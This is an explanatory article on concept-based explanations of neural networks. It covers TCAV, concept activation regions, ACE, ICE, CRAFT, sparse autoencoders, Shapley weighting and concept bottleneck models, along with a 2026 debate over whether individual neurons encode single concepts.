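# Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks and How to Generate Diverse Alternatives

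## What is a concept-based explanation, and what counts as an alternative one?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction using properties a person can name, called concepts, such as "stripes" in a photograph or "high heart rate" in a patient's record. It lists these concepts and gives each one a weight. The approach belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that exists because neural networks are accurate but opaque. Training sets a very large number of internal parameters, and nobody can tell from them why a given input led to a given answer. Most XAI methods assign importance to parts of the raw input, such as pixels or words. Concept-based methods are a smaller branch. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) sorts the concept-based work published between 2017 and July 2023 into nine categories.

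Often more than one list of concepts fits. An alternative explanation is a different concept-based explanation that meets the same stated standard of accuracy. This definition doesn't specify what the explanation describes or what "accuracy" refers to, and researchers have defined these in at least three incompatible ways.

### A heatmap and a list of concepts

When a network classifies a photograph as a tiger, a heatmap (also known as a saliency map) colours each pixel by its influence on that answer, and might highlight the animal's flank and head. A concept-based explanation might instead give "stripes" the largest weight, "orange" a smaller one and "jungle" the smallest. Orange and stripes occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted flank doesn't show whether the network relies on colour, pattern or both. The weight on "jungle" matters to whoever has to approve the network, because a network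 that relies on the background may fail on a tiger in a zoo.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) note in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that heatmaps show where a model attends but not what it recognises there. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), the heatmaps for photographs of faces were so similar that a viewer could hardly tell whether the network had learned to recognise a beard, lipstick or a suit. For a picture of a golf ball, the heatmaps mainly highlighted the ball and missed "grass", which the concept scores showed to be somewhat relevant.

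*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained classifiers on photographs with a written caption, such as "cab", so that a network could rely on the object or on the text. When 50 online workers were shown heatmaps, they correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is strong evidence against heatmaps for that task, but weaker evidence for concepts, because the workers rated only heatmaps. Concept explanations can also be easy to understand without being accurate. Kumar and Ahuja found that many visually compelling ones reproduce the network's outputs poorly.

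### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list, beginning with the pixels and ending with a score for every class. The numbers that an inner layer produces for one input are its activations. Cutting the network at an inner layer splits it into two functions:

$$f = g \circ h, \qquad f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

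Here $h$ turns the input $x$ into activations, and $g$ turns the activations into a prediction. (Notation varies between papers. Kumar and Ahuja write $f(g(x))$ for the same split.) *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes splitting VGG-16, an image classifier, at a layer where an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 25,088 activations in all. Each position responds to a square of the image 164 pixels wide. Layers nearer the output hold more abstract properties, so where the network is split affects which concepts a method can find.

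For the concepts themselves, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, offer a definition broad enough to cover most of the field. A concept is a function

$$c : \mathcal{X} \to [0,1],$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. The value 0 means that the property is absent from the input, 1 means that it is present, and values in between allow for degrees. "Stripes" might be 1 for a tiger in full view and 0.4 for one half hidden by grass.

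A concept is defined in terms of inputs only, so it exists whether or not any network detects it. Detection needs a further function $e$, which maps the activations to a value between 0 and 1. If $e(h(x))$ is close to $c(x)$ across many inputs, the activations encode the concept, but $g$ may still not use it. For example, a network can detect stripes and still classify by colour. An explanation therefore needs a weight for each concept as well as a list of concepts. A network's concept reliance is how much its label prediction depends on each concept.

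*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) defines a concept differently, loosely treating it as a vector that represents the activations of the relevant inputs. Kůr and colleagues would call such a vector one way of representing a concept inside a particular network. A weakness of their own definition is that it accepts any function with values between 0 and 1, including one that no person could name. The requirement that people understand the concept therefore has to be added to the mathematical definition.

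### Where the concepts come from

Post-hoc methods look for concepts in the activations of a trained network without changing the network. Other methods build the network around concepts from the start. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), $h$ outputs the concept values and $g$ predicts the label from those values alone. Prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored example parts, are also built around concepts.

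Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the usual trade-off between post-hoc and built-in explanations. A post-hoc explanation does not interfere with the network but may not reflect the real basis of its predictions, while a built-in one stays closer to that basis but may lose some accuracy. Built-in explanations still seem to need checking for faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reproduces what the model computes, although Kumar and Ahuja hold that merging explanation and model removes this need. Mumuni and Mumuni report that CBMs sometimes learn additional information unrelated to the labeled concepts, which a person who reads only the concept names would miss.

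Methods also differ in how they choose concepts. With named concepts, a person picks concepts such as "stripes" in advance and supplies examples or labels. Kumar and Ahuja object that such labels are expensive and subjective, and that a fixed vocabulary may omit something the network relies on. With discovered concepts, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in the activations, and a person then looks at typical images and tries to name each pattern, though some may have no name. More recently, researchers have had language models list the concepts, which gives each one a name without needing an expert. Both named and discovered concepts are used in both post-hoc and built-in methods.

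Experiments with named concepts need data that carry concept labels, and a few image collections recur throughout the literature:

- CUB contains 11,788 photographs of birds in 200 categories, and Caltech, which hosts it, lists 312 yes-or-no attributes per image, such as wing colour.
- AwA2 contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, for which ISTA (2017), an Austrian research institute, provides 85 attribute values per class.
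- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of everyday objects and animals in 10 classes and has no concept labels of its own.
- CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with attributes such as "young" and "wavy hair".

AwA2 assigns attributes to whole classes rather than to individual images, so every tiger photograph has the same value for "jungle", even one taken in a zoo. A network that scores well on "jungle" may therefore have learned little about backgrounds.

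### Dividing the credit between concepts

Many methods set the weights with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the concepts are the players and the model's output is the payoff. In an invented example, a network's score for "tiger" is 0.1 when neither "orange" nor "stripes" is present, 0.3 with orange alone, 0.5 with stripes alone and 0.9 with both. Shapley values divide the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 between the two concepts.

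The answer depends on the order in which the concepts arrive. Orange adds 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.4 if it comes after stripes (from 0.5 to 0.9). The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.3. Stripes adds 0.4 or 0.6, so its value is 0.5. Together they make 0.8, exactly the rise to be explained. With $m$ concepts in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the payoff when only the concepts in $S$ are present, the value of concept $i$ is

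$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The averaging matters most when concepts work only in combination. Yeh, Kim and colleagues give the extreme case, a model that computes the exclusive-or of several independent concepts, each present half the time. With two concepts, the output is "yes" when exactly one is present. Knowing only one concept predicts the output no better than a coin toss, but knowing both determines it. Testing each concept alone would therefore score both at zero, while Shapley values give each half the credit. The researchers' method, ConceptSHAP, applies the Shapley formula with a different payoff, completeness, which is how much of the model's output someone could recover from the concepts.

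The formula has practical drawbacks. The 85 attributes of AwA2 have about $4 \times 10^{25}$ combinations, so software works from a sample of them. Someone also has to decide what "absent" means. The usual reference value is zero, but setting "orange" to zero may also disturb "stripes" and produce activations that no real photograph would. A Shapley value also depends on the list of concepts. If the list included a second concept that duplicated "stripes", the two would share the credit, even though the network had not changed. Explanations based on different lists can therefore give "stripes" quite different weights without contradicting each other.

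### Three senses of "alternative"

The narrowest kind of alternative, which we call an *alternative description*, keeps the network fixed and changes the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja survey post-hoc methods that discover concepts by clustering activations, by factorising them into non-negative parts, or by singular value decomposition, another way of breaking a table of numbers into components. These methods can return different sets of concepts for the same network. Accuracy here means faithfulness to the network, so a second set that reproduces the network's outputs much less well is just a worse description.

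An *alternative model* is another network that is about as accurate as the original but relies on different concepts. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose loss (their error on the data) is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's loss. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten such networks together on AwA2 and tested them on tigers. They chose eight concepts, including "orange", "stripes", "paws" and "claws", reversed the predicted values of five at a time, and measured how much accuracy each network lost on the tiger images. Reversing the same five concepts left some networks' accuracy unchanged but reduced that of others by up to 99.5%. Equally accurate networks can therefore rely on very different concepts. Because the training procedure rewarded the networks for differing,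 the experiment shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce them.

A third usage comes from counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would change the prediction, and an *alternative counterfactual* is another such change. In Mumuni and Mumuni's example, a rejected loan application might be approved if the applicant had either a higher income or a better credit score. Age may also matter to the model, but the applicant can't change it. In their review, Yeh and colleagues apply the idea to concepts by asking which ones to alter. For the tiger, either removing the stripes or changing the colour might be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is accurate if the change really alters the prediction, and the change must usually stay within a size limit. "Counterfactual" has a separate technical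 meaning in the study of causes, so *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses "contrastive" for this kind of explanation.

The three senses differ in whether the alternatives can all be right. Two alternative descriptions can both be right, since "stripes" and "dark lines on pale fur" may pick out the same activations. They conflict when they imply different behaviour, for instance when one gives "jungle" a large weight and the other gives it none. So even for descriptions, Mumuni and Mumuni make too strong a claim when they argue, in discussing methods whose output varies from run to run, that if explanations of a prediction differ, "only one can be the true rationale". Alternative counterfactuals do not conflict, because a loan applicant may have several ways to get approved.

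When alternative explanations come from different models, each may be true of its own network but doesn't explain another network's decisions. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes offering an expert "multiple alternative explanations" of a dataset, so that the expert can choose the one that makes most sense. Each proposed set of concepts has its own fitted parameters for predicting the concepts and for predicting the label from them. An expert who prefers a different set is therefore choosing a different model, and some individual predictions may change.

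## How is an already trained network explained through concepts?

Post-hoc methods leave the network unchanged, so two post-hoc explanations of one network describe the same function, $f = g \circ h$. They differ only because the analyst chose a different layer, set of images, number of concepts, or random starting point. A finished explanation rarely shows these choices, but changing any of them can produce an alternative description.

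### Testing a concept that a person has named

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with examples. A user could, for instance, test whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. The sets can be small. For one class, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
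2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations in one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from the others. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line in a space with many dimensions.
4. The user takes the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, $v$.
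5. For each zebra photograph, the user computes whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved a very small step along $v$.

Write $g_k$ for the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class $k$, and $X_k$ for the test images of that class. The sensitivity $s(x)$ of one image, and the TCAV score of the whole class, are

$$s(x) = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : s(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

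If the zebra score rises along $v$ for 83 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.83. The formula uses only the sign of $s(x)$, so a photograph whose zebra score would barely rise counts as much as one whose score would rise sharply. A TCAV score of 0.83 therefore does not mean that stripes supply 83% of the zebra score. If only a linear step follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

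Any two sets of pictures have some boundary between them, so even a random "concept" yields a vector and a score. To guard against this, the researchers trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then used a t-test to compare the scores with 0.5, the average they would expect from a meaningless direction, which raises the class score as often as it lowers it. A concept that scores near 0.83 in every run passes, but one whose score swings between 0.9 and 0.2 does not. The test is two-sided, so a concept with consistently low scores also passes, as evidence against the class. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Passing shows only that the effect has a stable direction, since with 500 runs even an average of 0.52 could pass.

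The best evidence that TCAV measures reliance comes from the captioned photographs described earlier. Removing the captions showed how much each network had depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely followed that result. The researchers also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. For mild cases, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and it often graded mild cases too severely. The doctor they consulted wanted to make the network give that sign less weight.

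The result can depend on which layer is tested. In GoogLeNet, "striped" influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while the influence of a race concept on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. The choice of example pictures matters at least as much. When the researchers built a vector from pictures of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because executives wear suits. A vector represents whatever its examples share, which may differ from the concept's name, so two users who test "stripes" with different pictures may be measuring different properties. The vector also depends on the counterexamples. Training the "striped" vector against "dotted" and "meshed" pictures instead of random ones captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

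### When no straight boundary fits

TCAV assumes that a hyperplane can separate the activations of striped things from those of everything else. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object that nothing in training makes this likely, because the network is trained with class labels and no concept labels. Their example has two striped classes, tiger and zebra, and two without stripes, lion and cow. If the activations of the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, a linear final layer can tell all four classes apart because each corner lies in a different direction from the center. But no straight line separates the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows.

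Their alternative replaces the direction with a region. A kernel $\kappa$ is a function that gives a larger number the closer two sets of activations lie to each other. For $N$ examples with the concept, $x_n^+$, and $N$ without it, $x_n^-$, the concept density at a point $z$ is

$$\rho(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\bigl(z, h(x_n^+)\bigr) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\bigl(z, h(x_n^-)\bigr).$$

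The stripes region covers the areas where activations of striped examples cluster, even if they form two separate clusters. In practice, a support vector classifier determines the region's border and needs to store only some of the examples. The counterpart of the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. If the activations of 90 out of 100 tiger photographs fall inside the stripes region, the TCAR score is 0.90.

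Crabbé and van der Schaar found that regions described the scatter of concepts more accurately than hyperplanes did, and that TCAR scores agreed better with human annotations of which classes have which concepts. That agreement doesn't show that the network relies on the concepts, because TCAR doesn't use $g$ and so measures only whether the network detects them. TCAV at least tests how the class score responds to a concept. "Jungle" could get a high TCAR score for tigers just because most tiger photographs show jungle. Besides the layer and the examples, the user of a region also chooses the kernel and how quickly it falls off with distance, and a narrower kernel can split one region into several.

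### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

A user of either method learns only about concepts that somebody thought to test. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removes this limit with ACE, a method that takes a trained classifier and images of one class and returns a ranked set of concepts. The researchers took 50 photographs per class and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the larger segments would capture objects and the smaller ones textures. They enlarged every segment to the network's input size, filled the rest of the frame with grey, and recorded the activations in a late layer of the classifier Inception-V3.

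Segments with similar activations should look similar, so the researchers next grouped them by activation using k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns every segment to the nearest one. They chose 25 clusters and kept the 40 segments closest to each centre. Then they discarded clusters that were too small or came from only a few photographs, such as the grass in a single picture of a police van. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and its segments are the example pictures for a TCAV score. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes the cluster centres themselves as the concept activation vectors.

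People found the clusters coherent. When asked to pick the odd one out of six images, 30 participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. They had more trouble naming the clusters, and on average only about 56% described a cluster with the most common word or a synonym. The network's predictions also depended on the concepts. When the researchers removed the five most important ones from the images, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Unexpectedly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of 50 training images that the researchers inspected. Even when they scattered a class's four top concepts at random over a blank image, the network recognised more than 80% of the images for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, although nothing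 in the picture had the shape of an animal.

ACE's results depend on many settings. Ghorbani and colleagues set k-means to produce 25 clusters per class, but another clustering algorithm they tried typically produced 30 to 70. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses an earlier layer and produces 10 clusters by default. Its users therefore see a shorter list for the same network, probably with more textures and fewer objects. K-means also starts from random centres, so changing the random seed can move segments from one cluster to another. ACE can also return near-duplicates. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network treats these as different things or whether a single "ocean" concept would be enough.

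### Factorising the activations

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that is half stripes and half grass has to count as one or the other. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clusters with amounts. Their method, ICE, needs no segments either, because the layers of an image classifier already divide the picture into a grid. ICE stacks the activations of every grid position in every image into one table $V$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to $V$:

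$$\min_{S,\,P}\; \lVert V - SP \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0.$$

The rows of $P$ are the concept directions, and $S$ gives the amount of each concept at every position. The method, called non-negative matrix factorisation, minimises the total error, measured by $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because the entries of $P$ and $S$ cannot be negative, concepts can only add together at a position and never cancel each other, which tends to make each concept look like a part of the image.

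A table with three positions and three channels is small enough to factorise by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4&1\\1&4&3\\4&8&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first position contains three units of the first concept and one of the second: $3 \times (1,1,0) + 1 \times (0,1,1) = (3,4,1)$. But the same table has another exact factorisation with two concepts:

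$$\begin{pmatrix}3&4&1\\1&4&3\\4&8&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4&1\\1&4&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the first position contains only the first concept. The choice of factorisation also changes the concepts' weights. In ICE, a concept's weight for a class is its direction multiplied by the class weights $W$ of the network's final layer, or $PW$ for all concepts together. Suppose that the class score depends only on the first channel, so $W = (1,0,0)$. The two concepts then have weights of 1 and 0 in the first factorisation, which makes the second concept irrelevant to the class, but weights of 3 and 1 in the second factorisation, which makes both relevant. Both factorisations reproduce every activation and score exactly, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

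Real activations rarely factorise exactly, which leaves fewer possible sets of concepts but still more than one. The usual algorithms start from random numbers, so different runs can produce different concepts. Zhang and colleagues point out that non-negative factorisation also finds a new set of directions whenever the number of concepts changes, so moving from ten concepts to eleven may change the first ten. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older technique, keeps its existing directions and adds one. In their tests, PCA reproduced the network's predictions somewhat better and clustering did worst, but they judged the non-negative concepts the most interpretable in their experiment with human participants. ICE's weights are the same for every image only if it is applied to the last layer before the final averaging and linear step. At earlier layers, the weights are averages over the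 chosen images, so a different set of images would change them.

CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, also uses non-negative factorisation. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) divides CRAFT into two phases, extracting concepts and estimating the importance of each, and argues that other extraction methods have the same two phases. CRAFT can recursively decompose a concept from one layer in another, so the analyst chooses both where to start and how far to go. For the same network, an analyst might report "tiger's face" after stopping early, or "whiskers" and "eyes" after decomposing further.

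### Subspaces and sparse features

All the methods so far except concept regions represent a concept by a single direction. A colour can vary in both hue and brightness, and one direction cannot represent both. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) therefore gives each concept a subspace of the activation space, which can be a plane or have more dimensions. It splits the activations into one part per subspace and a residual for what the concepts do not cover. Together, these add up exactly to the original activations.

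Any division of the activation space into non-overlapping subspaces gives an exact decomposition, as long as it includes the residual. For example, the activations $(3,4,1)$ equal both $(3,4,0) + (0,0,1)$ and $(3,0,0) + (0,4,1)$. An analyst who changes the layer, the images, or the number and size of the subspaces will get a different decomposition that is equally exact. Choosing which subspaces count as concepts therefore requires a criterion other than exactness.

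Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, mainly for language models, because many single neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image model Inception v1, for instance, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that this mixing makes neurons a poor unit for human understanding. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by rewriting the network's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set.

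For activations $z$, the value $a_i$ of feature $i$ and the rebuilt activations $\hat z$ are

$$a_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot z + b_i), \qquad \hat z = \sum_i a_i u_i + c,$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$, the directions $u_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes most values to zero. The earlier table shows how this penalty affects the choice between descriptions. Suppose the autoencoder has all four concept directions available, each scaled to length one. The penalty is then about $5.7\lambda$ for writing $(3,4,1)$ as a mixture of the first pair and about $5.1\lambda$ for writing it as one feature in the direction $(3,4,1)$, so it favours the single feature. The analyst chooses the penalty's strength $\lambda$,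 the layer, the training data and the number of features. With more features, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones. Training starts from random numbers here too, and a later section examines how much the features change between seeds.

### What the methods share

Although these methods differ in their algorithms, Kůr and colleagues show that those which rebuild the activations have a common form, which they call a concept autoencoder. An encoder $E$ turns the activations into concept values, and a decoder $D$ turns the concept values back into activations. The rest of the network then makes its prediction from the rebuilt activations:

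$$f_A(x) = g\bigl(D(E(h(x)))\bigr).$$

| Method | Encoder | Decoder | Choices that yield another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1 for the nearest cluster centre, 0 for the rest | The nearest centre | Layer, images, segment sizes, number of clusters, random seed |
| ICE | Non-negative amount of each concept at each grid position | Sum of the directions, each multiplied by its amount | Layer, images, number of concepts, random seed |
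| CRAFT | Non-negative amount of each concept, one number per input | The same sum | As for ICE, plus how far to decompose each concept |
| MCD | The part of the activations in each subspace | Sum of the parts, including the residual | Layer, images, number and size of subspaces |
| Sparse autoencoder | A weighted sum for each feature, with negative values set to zero | The same sum as ICE, plus a constant | Layer, training data, number of features, penalty, random seed |

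The shared form shows that the concept values and their weights describe $f_A$, the network with rebuilt activations, whose predictions may differ from those of $f$. A smaller rebuilding error leaves less room for disagreement, provided that small changes to the input of $g$ do not change its output much. TCAV and concept regions have no decoder, so their users can test whether "stripes" matters but have no comparable way to find out how much of the network's computation the tested concepts leave out.

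Once the concepts are fixed, the analyst must choose a rule for weighting them. Kůr and colleagues compare three. Insertion measures how the score changes when one concept is added to an otherwise empty description, and occlusion measures how it changes when one concept is removed from the full description. The third rule multiplies each concept's value by the gradient of the score. When the decoder and everything after it are linear apart from a constant, as in ICE, all three rules give identical weights. Otherwise the weights can differ, even for the same network, layer and concepts. If a class score were the product of two concept values, both equal to 1, insertion would give each concept a weight of 0, because adding either one alone leaves the score at 0, while occlusion would give each a weight of 1.

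ConceptSHAP avoids the choice between starting with no concepts and starting with all of them, because Shapley values average over both and everything in between. Yeh, Kim and colleagues calculate these values from the completeness of each set of concepts, which they measure with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how closely the activations align with each concept's direction and sets weak matches to zero. A trained decoder turns the results back into activations, which the original $g$ classifies. The resulting accuracy, rescaled, is the completeness of that set of concepts.

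ConceptSHAP's division of the completeness score reveals overlap between concepts, such as ACE's duplicate seas. Suppose that "wavy sea" and "calm sea" each reach a completeness of 0.6 alone and 0.7 together. Whichever is added second contributes only 0.1, so each gets the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35. Without "calm sea", the value of "wavy sea" would rise to 0.6. TCAV would give both a high score because it tests each concept separately. The ConceptSHAP values also depend on the layer, threshold and set of test images. Each subset of concepts in principle needs its own decoder, which adds computation.

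### Concepts that no user proposed

The discovery methods described so far build their concepts from the images they receive. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, object that for zebras this tends to produce patches of zebra, which explain less than "stripes" would. Their method, RLPO (reinforcement learning-based preference optimisation), creates new images with Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from text, and adjusts it until its pictures score well on TCAV.

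RLPO begins with about 20 seed words, which a question-answering model extracts from images of the class. At each step, a learning algorithm picks one of the words, and Stable Diffusion generates a batch of pictures from it. RLPO splits the batch into two groups and computes a TCAV score for each, without a person judging the pictures. If neither group reaches a threshold, such as 0.7, RLPO adjusts Stable Diffusion to produce pictures more like those in the higher-scoring group. The learning algorithm also receives a reward that grows with the score, so it learns to pick words that lead to high scores.

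For GoogLeNet's "zebra" class, the top three concepts were generated from the words "stripes", "running" and "mud". The "running" pictures showed trees, which matched the background of zebra photographs. Taparia and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning engineers which of the concepts mattered to the network. All chose "stripes" and some chose "mud", but most missed "running". In a larger survey, laypeople failed to recognise a generated concept as important in about 92% of their answers, and experts in 65%. For concepts taken from the class images, the figures were 7% and 10%.

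Such answers could mean that RLPO finds things people overlook, or that it finds pictures that raise the TCAV score without playing much part in real predictions. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because RLPO optimises it directly. A better check is to delete the matching regions from real photographs. When the researchers did this, the three zebra concepts ranked in the same order of importance as in the TCAV scores, with stripes first and mud last. For "tiger", RLPO gave the blurry background as much importance as the orange and black fur. Testing the network on photographs of tigers in zoos would reveal this kind of reliance on the background.

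The seed words influence the explanation more than chance does. Over three runs, images generated from the same word were almost identical on one similarity measure (0.99 out of 1), while images from different words scored between 0.67 and 0.73. A user who wants a different explanation should therefore change the words, the layer or the image generator before trying a new random seed. RLPO also cannot find a concept that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, cannot draw.

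### Do single neurons already carry one concept?

Many of these choices exist only because the analyst has to build concepts out of the activations. If each neuron already stood for one concept, the encoder could read the concepts directly from the neurons, and the analyst would not have to fit a dictionary or choose a number of concepts and a seed. In 2026, researchers disputed whether individual neurons do stand for single concepts, mostly in language models.

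In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread its own evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron known for responding to both cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. In the essay, Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of Inception v1 on flaws in its architecture. With ordinary improvements and the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In language models, according to the essay, about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activations are counted separately.

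Two other studies support this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found in January that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John" to the output. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or by its output.

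The older view still has defenders. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, described each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by the blogger inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token, or piece of text, to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation that lists thousands of them is too long to read, and someone still has to choose which ones to group or leave out.

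## How do networks that predict through concepts work?

The designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) choose the concepts first and train one layer of the network to output them, whereas an analyst explaining a finished network has to work out which properties its activations encode. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the usual form of the design. Earlier networks of this kind had been less accurate than ordinary ones, so predicting through concepts had seemed to mean accepting lower accuracy.

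### Two predictors and one loss

In a CBM, $h$ is the concept predictor, which outputs one score for each of $k$ concepts, and $g$ is the label predictor, which receives only those scores. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ neurons and add a penalty during training when a neuron's output differs from its concept label. Every training example must have a label $y$ and concept labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$, but the trained model takes only the input.

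Joint training minimises both kinds of error at once, over all training examples $i$:

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, L_Y\bigl(g(h(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\bigl(h_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\bigr) \Bigr].$$

The first term is the label loss and the second is the concept loss. The developer chooses $\lambda$. The concept labels may have little effect on training if $\lambda$ is near zero. When $\lambda$ is very large, the network fits the concepts first and then predicts the label as well as it can from the resulting scores.

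There are two other ways to train a CBM. In independent training, the developer trains the two parts separately, using the true concept labels as input to the label predictor, and connects them only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the developer trains the concept predictor first, then trains the label predictor on its output. Koh and colleagues compared all three methods on CUB, with 112 of its attributes as concepts, and on about 36,000 knee x-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

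| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Error on bird species | Typical error on x-rays, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Output of the finished concept predictor | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Output of a concept predictor that is still changing | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays, and joint training recovered most of the loss. The bird models got about 3% of the individual concepts wrong, whereas linear classifiers that predicted the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations got 9% wrong. Someone who already knows which concepts matter therefore has a good reason to train the network to predict them.

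### Correcting a concept

Because the label depends only on the concept scores, a person can change a score and see what happens to the label. Suppose that a CBM must distinguish the indigo bunting, which has a blue breast and a cone-shaped bill, from the grey catbird. In this invented example, its label predictor computes

$$\text{bunting} = 4 \times \text{blue breast} + \text{cone bill}, \qquad \text{catbird} = 4 \times \text{grey breast} - \text{cone bill}.$$

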